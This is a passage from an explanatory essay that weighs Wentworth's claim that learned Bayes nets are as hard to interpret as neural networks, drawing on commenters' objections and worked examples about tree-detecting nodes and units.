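| 3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.1% |

Anyone can see from these numbers alone how the node will go wrong. An oak gives shade and drops its leaves, so it gets 90 per cent. A low hawthorn hedge blossoms and drops its leaves, so it also gets 90 per cent. A spruce only gives shade, so it gets 10 per cent.

Now take a neuron with the same three inputs, each 0 or 1:

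a = f(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)

As before, f turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron fires when at least two signs are present, so it makes the same mistakes as the node and is just as easy to check, which supports Wentworth's view. Both are easy to check because each has only three inputs, and we know what they mean. A unit in an image classifier may depend on about 150,000 pixel values, and a Bayes net that inferred "tree" from the same pixels would not be easier to read just because it was a Bayes net.

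### Designed or learned

One commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that learning, rather than depth, makes deep networks hard to interpret. A network can be interpretable if a person chooses what each neuron should mean and sets the weights accordingly. Small Bayes nets are easy to interpret for the same reason, and would lose this advantage if they learned their structure from data.

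Another commenter argues that design matters even in large systems. Engineers can train one part of a system to predict where the lanes on a road are and test that part against real lane boundaries, or they can train the whole system end to end, adjusting every part only to improve overall performance. The commenter expects systems built from parts with assigned jobs to reach a larger scale before something goes badly wrong. If such a system also spends most of its computing power on inference and planning, its world model could be much smaller and have simpler concepts than a network with the same performance.

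Wentworth agrees that this makes a quantitative difference, but argues that the central problem is the same because most interpretability work, on either kind of system, is about how the internals correspond to the world. The commenter largely accepts this for probabilistic models that learn, and isn't sure whether the remaining difference is large. Concept bottleneck models suggest that the difference can be real but limited. Their units match their assigned labels well, but can also encode information that the labels don't cover.

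A third objection is that engineers give symbols their meaning by deciding how each one relates to the system's inputs. Wentworth replies that large programs written by people are also uninterpretable. Their variables stop matching what they supposedly represent, and many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind. For example, a variable called "tree_count" might increase by one for each photograph of a tree, so a tree that appears in three photographs is counted three times.

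Wentworth adds that the problem is much worse when a system generates its own structure. His critic takes this as a concession, because nobody had claimed that hand-built systems were perfectly interpretable, and a programmer's mistake seems easier to fix than an opaque labelling process. Wentworth answers that a fair comparison needs systems with the same abilities. A logical or probabilistic model could do whatever a deep network does, but not if a person had to write its whole structure by hand.

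This answer makes the claim more plausible but narrower. The claim now covers only large probabilistic models that learn their own structure, which excludes the garden model and most others that people draw.

### Names that come with the data

Another commenter disputes that a model has the same content when its variables are given random names. The original names came with the data, and without them the model describes an unknown process rather than a known one.

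Alex Khripin, who describes the green-pixel detector in *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, makes a similar point about where the values come from. They may come from simple procedures that anyone can inspect, such as reading a calendar for "season" or a valve sensor for "sprinkler". A deep network might learn to override the sensor when other evidence suggests that it is broken. This could make the network more reliable, but it would be hard to tell from the training data when it will override the sensor. A programmer can also write code to handle a sensor fault that has never happened, which a network can't learn to do from examples.

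These replies are right about observed nodes, although the sensor, not the name, connects the node to the world. But a neural network has measured inputs too. A pixel value is the brightness at a known position, and its connection to the camera is as good as the rain node's connection to the gauge. We should therefore compare observed nodes with pixels, and latent nodes with hidden units.

The garden model has an advantage because someone measured rain directly instead of inferring it from pixels. Trees are harder to measure directly. The city can send a surveyor to every site or train an image classifier to do the surveyor's job. If it feeds the classifier's answers into the node, the node is only as accurate as the classifier, so someone has to check the classifier instead.

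### How many parts?

Steven Byrnes argues in the comments that a probabilistic model might need fewer parts than a deep network to do the same job. A later review of the post compares a probabilistic model with M unlabelled parameters to a network with N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously more interpretable, and Wentworth's title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The reviewer thinks Wentworth makes a true and important point, but would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

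If checking one parameter takes ten minutes, checking five takes less than an hour and checking 5,000 takes about 21 working weeks. Checking a model with a quadrillion parameters would take about 19 billion years without a break. A thousandfold reduction, to a trillion parameters, would still leave about 19 million years of work, which is more than anyone could do.

It is also unclear that M would be much smaller than N. One commenter expects flexible probabilistic programs to generally need about as many parameters as deep networks. The commenter thinks far fewer would be enough only if people understood the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in some physics experiments, or if the data were so noisy that a simple model captured everything useful. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* tentatively suggests that the hard-to-interpret parts of networks come from the domain they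 train on, not from their structure. If so, any model that learned the same domain would also have parts that are hard to interpret.

A large model is also unlikely to have labels because, as another commenter points out, nobody would have time to write them for a billion nodes. Nathan Helm-Burger, replying to Khripin, imagines a billion-node Bayes net in which every node has an accurate description, a few paragraphs long, that lets people translate its value into observations of the world. He thinks this net would be more interpretable than a neural network, so he disagrees with Wentworth's strict claim. But he still wouldn't trust it with critical decisions, because its complexity would overwhelm people. If making large models safe for such decisions took 1,000 units of progress, he guesses that converting them into labelled Bayes nets would provide between 1 and 5.

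Helm-Burger's figures are only a guess, but labels would have to be extremely accurate for people to rely on them at this scale. If 99 per cent of the labels were right, 10 million would be wrong. If a conclusion depended on 100 nodes and the errors were independent, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that all 100 labels were right.

The commenter gwern suggests that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. A researcher in probabilistic programming gives three counterexamples: the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. These are large and useful, and the researcher considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models, even if no single person understands all of any one program. But people designed and wrote these programs, so they aren't evidence that a learned model of the same size would be interpretable.

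### Knowing how the parts work together

Bayes nets have another advantage, which doesn't depend on their labels. People who use a Bayes net directly know from the start what inference algorithm they are running on it. One commenter points out that it would be a great advance in interpretability to discover that a neural network was carrying out a standard inference algorithm on some huge Bayes net, even if nobody could interpret the Bayes net itself.

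Wentworth calls this a decent argument and partly accepts it. He adds that a Bayes net without its inference algorithm has much the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits in which each part depends directly on only a few others.

Knowing the procedure allows one extra test. In the city's model, a value of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of whatever the node represents. If the node represents "tree", about 900 of every 1,000 sites with this value should have trees. If a surveyor finds 650 with trees and 250 with hedges, "tree or hedge" fits better. A hidden unit with an activation of 0.9 can't be tested this way, because its scale has no fixed meaning. The test isn't decisive, since a node with the right name can have inaccurate probabilities if the model has the wrong arrows.

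#### Tracing a decision

Writing a model as a decision tree, a series of questions in which each depends on the previous answer, doesn't by itself make the model understandable. A commenter who works on program synthesis, in which computers write programs automatically, prefers decision trees to neural networks because people can follow every step that led to a decision. Someone else replies that a decision tree that imitated GPT-3, a large language model, would still be very hard to understand. One could trace any single decision but not predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. It also seems possible to turn any network with neurons like the one above into an exactly equivalent decision tree, though the tree could be extremely large.

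Ash Gray says that this exchange mixes up two aspects of interpretability. "White-boxing" means understanding how the internal parts produce the output, and decision trees are much easier to understand in this way. "Grounding" means ensuring that the names in the boxes correspond to the right features of the world, and here the two kinds of system are more alike. Tracing a decision through the renamed garden model might correctly show that one random string is true because another is, but that explanation wouldn't mention rain.

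However, the two aspects aren't independent. The arrows in the city's model show that only shade, leaves and blossom affect the "tree" node, which rules out many possible meanings. Another commenter notes that a person can recognise a Fourier transform (a standard way to split a signal into waves) without knowing what the symbols represent.

In some models, a component's structure determines what it represents. The researcher in probabilistic programming describes a 2019 system by Saad and others that models a series of measurements using mathematical components for repeating patterns, linear trends and sudden changes. A component that repeats every twelve months is periodic whatever its name, and anyone can verify this from the formula. But being a tree isn't a mathematical property, so no formula can show whether a node represents trees.

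The researcher therefore separates structural interpretability from the problem of uninformative names, and suggests that language models could help with the names. A sceptic replies that these methods work on small examples, such as handwritten characters, but that a program that models the whole world might be a billion times more complicated, so its structure might be uninterpretable too.

#### Changing a node to see what it does

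One commenter suggests that generative models are more interpretable than others because a researcher can change a node and see which part of the picture changes. Wentworth replies that people can intervene on neural networks as well, and that in large systems, changing one node at a time is the wrong way to intervene on a high-level concept, even in a probabilistic causal model. The commenter answers that GANs are neural networks too, and that a generative model would make the problem visible. If changing a single node altered only a small patch of the picture, the node clearly wouldn't represent anything high-level. This argument favours models that generate their observations, and it applies equally to labelled nodes and to hidden units, such as the tree units that Bau and colleagues removed.

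### Do people need to understand the internals?

For Wentworth, a representation of trees must robustly track trees. One reader thinks it matters more how close the system's concept is to the human concept than how close it is to reality. By this standard, a node that treats palms and plastic Christmas trees just as people do is easy to interpret, even if a botanist would classify them differently. A researcher would still have to test the node, but against people's judgements rather than against actual trees, and would test a neuron the same way. The standard favours Bayes nets only if their nodes use human concepts. Another commenter says that people usually assume they do, but Wentworth's argument is a reason to doubt that assumption.

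A more radical alternative is to do without human understanding. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a programme in which the explanation of a network is written for an algorithm, and might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the expected value of some measure of the network's output, such as how often the output is harmful. If this worked, one could check an important property of a system without connecting any of its units to a concept such as "tree". It would not show whether a particular unit stands for trees, but it weakens the second step of Wentworth's argument because it suggests another way to make an uninterpreted model predictable.

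### Four cases

People in this debate have compared several kinds of node with several kinds of unit. To separate them, suppose the city has four models, each with about a thousand internal quantities. In each model, someone thinks that a particular quantity stands for "there is a tree at this site".

| Quantity | Who proposes "tree"? | What connects it to trees? | Which rivals remain? | Tests of match | Tests of use |
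|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured node, with values from a surveyor | Whoever set up the survey | The surveyor's visits | Few, mainly the surveyor's errors and borderline cases such as saplings | Send a second surveyor | Change the value and see which predictions change |
| Hand-named latent node | The designer | The signs, and any arrows or probabilities that the designer fixed | Anything with similar signs, such as a hawthorn hedge | Survey some sites and check the node's probabilities | Set the node and see whether the predicted signs suit a tree |
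| Learned latent node | Whoever names it after training | The signs, and the learning method's assumptions | Anything with similar signs, and often other latents that fit the data equally well | Survey some sites, then retrain the model and see whether the node reappears | Set the node and compare the predicted signs with real ones |
| Hidden unit | A researcher or an automatic method, after training | Its inputs, its effects, and any training labels that mention trees | Anything that fires it in the same way, and other units or directions that match as well | Survey some sites and measure precision and recall, including on hedges and spruces | Ablate the unit, or copy its value from one site to another |

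Wentworth's claim is false for the measured node. The city can check what the node means by asking where its data come from. It doesn't need to rederive the meaning from the mathematics, test the other 999 quantities in the model, or run the model.

A hand-named latent node is easier to check than a hidden unit as long as its designer fixes the arrows and probabilities, because people can then read off the node's behaviour, as in the spruce example. This changes if the city fits the probabilities to data. Three yes-or-no signs provide seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven numbers to fit, so the data will usually determine these numbers, except for which value of the node means "yes". But the node will then stand for whatever division of the sites best explains the three signs. In a district full of conifers and hawthorn, that might be a division between plants that lose their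 leaves and everything else, even though the node is still labelled "tree".

Wentworth's claim comes closest to holding for the learned latent node and the hidden unit. Both get their names after training, and the same survey of sites tests either name. The node's value is a probability, unlike the hidden unit's, but the hidden unit may be more closely connected to trees. If annotators labelled the training sites "tree" or "no tree", training rewarded the unit for helping to predict those labels. A latent variable that learned only from unlabelled signs wasn't rewarded for this. So a hidden unit can be easier to interpret as a representation of trees than a learned node.

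The table also relies on the assumption that a single quantity has a meaning of its own. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) places models on a scale according to whether their parts can be interpreted locally or only holistically, and argues that a model's position doesn't depend on how idealised it is. The garden model is near the local end. A layer in superposition is closer to the holistic end, because its neurons have a clear meaning only in combination. A large Bayes net that learned its own latents could be there too, since Wentworth suggests that changing single nodes is the wrong way to intervene on high-level concepts.

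### Finding a meaning and confirming one

Wentworth's post covers two tasks, finding out what an unlabelled quantity represents and checking whether a quantity represents trees. His procedure of removing the labels and rederiving their meanings belongs to the first task, while his claim about the node labelled "tree" belongs to the second. A label can make the first task much easier even if it doesn't help with the second.

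In the earlier example of chance matches, a unit that fired at random had a 0.13 per cent chance of being right about trees on at least 17 of 20 pictures. A score of 17 would be good evidence for the name "tree" if the researcher had chosen it beforehand. But if the researcher tries all 1,825 concepts that Bau and colleagues used, an average of about 2.4 will reach that score by luck.

A labelled node comes with a proposed concept to test. This is an advantage, but a small one if the concept is "tree", because anyone can propose "tree" for a hidden unit too and test it on new pictures. Once both have the same proposed name, checking the match requires the same pictures, the same answer key and the same difficult cases, such as hedges. The label may tempt people to leave out those cases, which was McDermott's worry about names.

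The advantage is larger when nobody would think of the right name. Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails got a long and misleading description because "rails" wasn't on the list. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted millions of features from production language models, but that turning internal representations into concepts people understand remains hard, and that some features may have no useful interpretation. A designer who built the corresponding node by hand would at least know what it was supposed to be, but would have had to think of the concept before the model learned it.

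Wentworth returns to this difficulty in a later dialogue, *why not just train for interpretability*. Its naive character proposes building networks in the shape of decision trees, because decision trees are interpretable. The reply is that people tried this in the 2000s with random forests, which combine many decision trees. They could often find some interpretable structure in a forest, but they couldn't tell what its pieces represented just by looking. Wentworth calls the problem "qualitatively similar" to that of today's networks. He argues that the world has a preferred set of categories, which people have to discover, and he compares guessing them in advance to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city.

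One comment on the dialogue supports him with an example from biology. The commenter spent months designing a language model for DNA whose neurons would be easy to interpret. Many neurons corresponded to recognisable concepts, but not to ones the commenter could have guessed beforehand. The commenter had hoped to find one neuron for each of two motifs, CRP and FNR, which are 22 letters long and read the same on both strands. Instead, the model had a group of neurons, each active at a single position within the motifs. It handled CRP well without using a single direction for it. A designer who had set aside a node for CRP would have imposed a concept that this model represented differently.

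Another commenter, who had worked on networks with very few connections, thinks Wentworth is too pessimistic. Sparse autoencoders assume little except that few features are active at once, yet their features seem closer to the right concepts than neurons do. Requiring features to have few connections as well made some mechanisms much simpler to describe. This suggests that researchers can guess part of the structure, see whether the result becomes clearer and then guess more. A third participant says useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The commenter who worked on sparse connections considers that figure pessimistic, because the team hadn't tried hard to make the method efficient, but doesn't expect it to become as efficient as ordinary training.

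Wentworth is mostly right about large models that learn their own latent variables. Calling those variables nodes doesn't reveal what they represent, and researchers would have to name them using the same methods they use for hidden units. But "exactly as hard" is too strong even here, because people know how a Bayes net combines its nodes, as Wentworth partly accepts. Measured nodes, and nodes in small models with fixed probabilities, are much easier to check than hidden units.

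These discussions include no direct comparison of how hard the two kinds of model are to check. One commenter mentions the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a video-game competition in which programs without neural networks outperformed those with them, but the competition measured how well the programs played. A direct test would be to train a probabilistic model and a neural network of similar size and accuracy on the same photographs. One group of people would try to work out what each model's internal quantities mean without being given names for them. Another group would get names for all of them, some deliberately wrong, and try to identify the wrong ones. If Wentworth's claim is right, both groups should do about as well on the nodes as on the hidden units.
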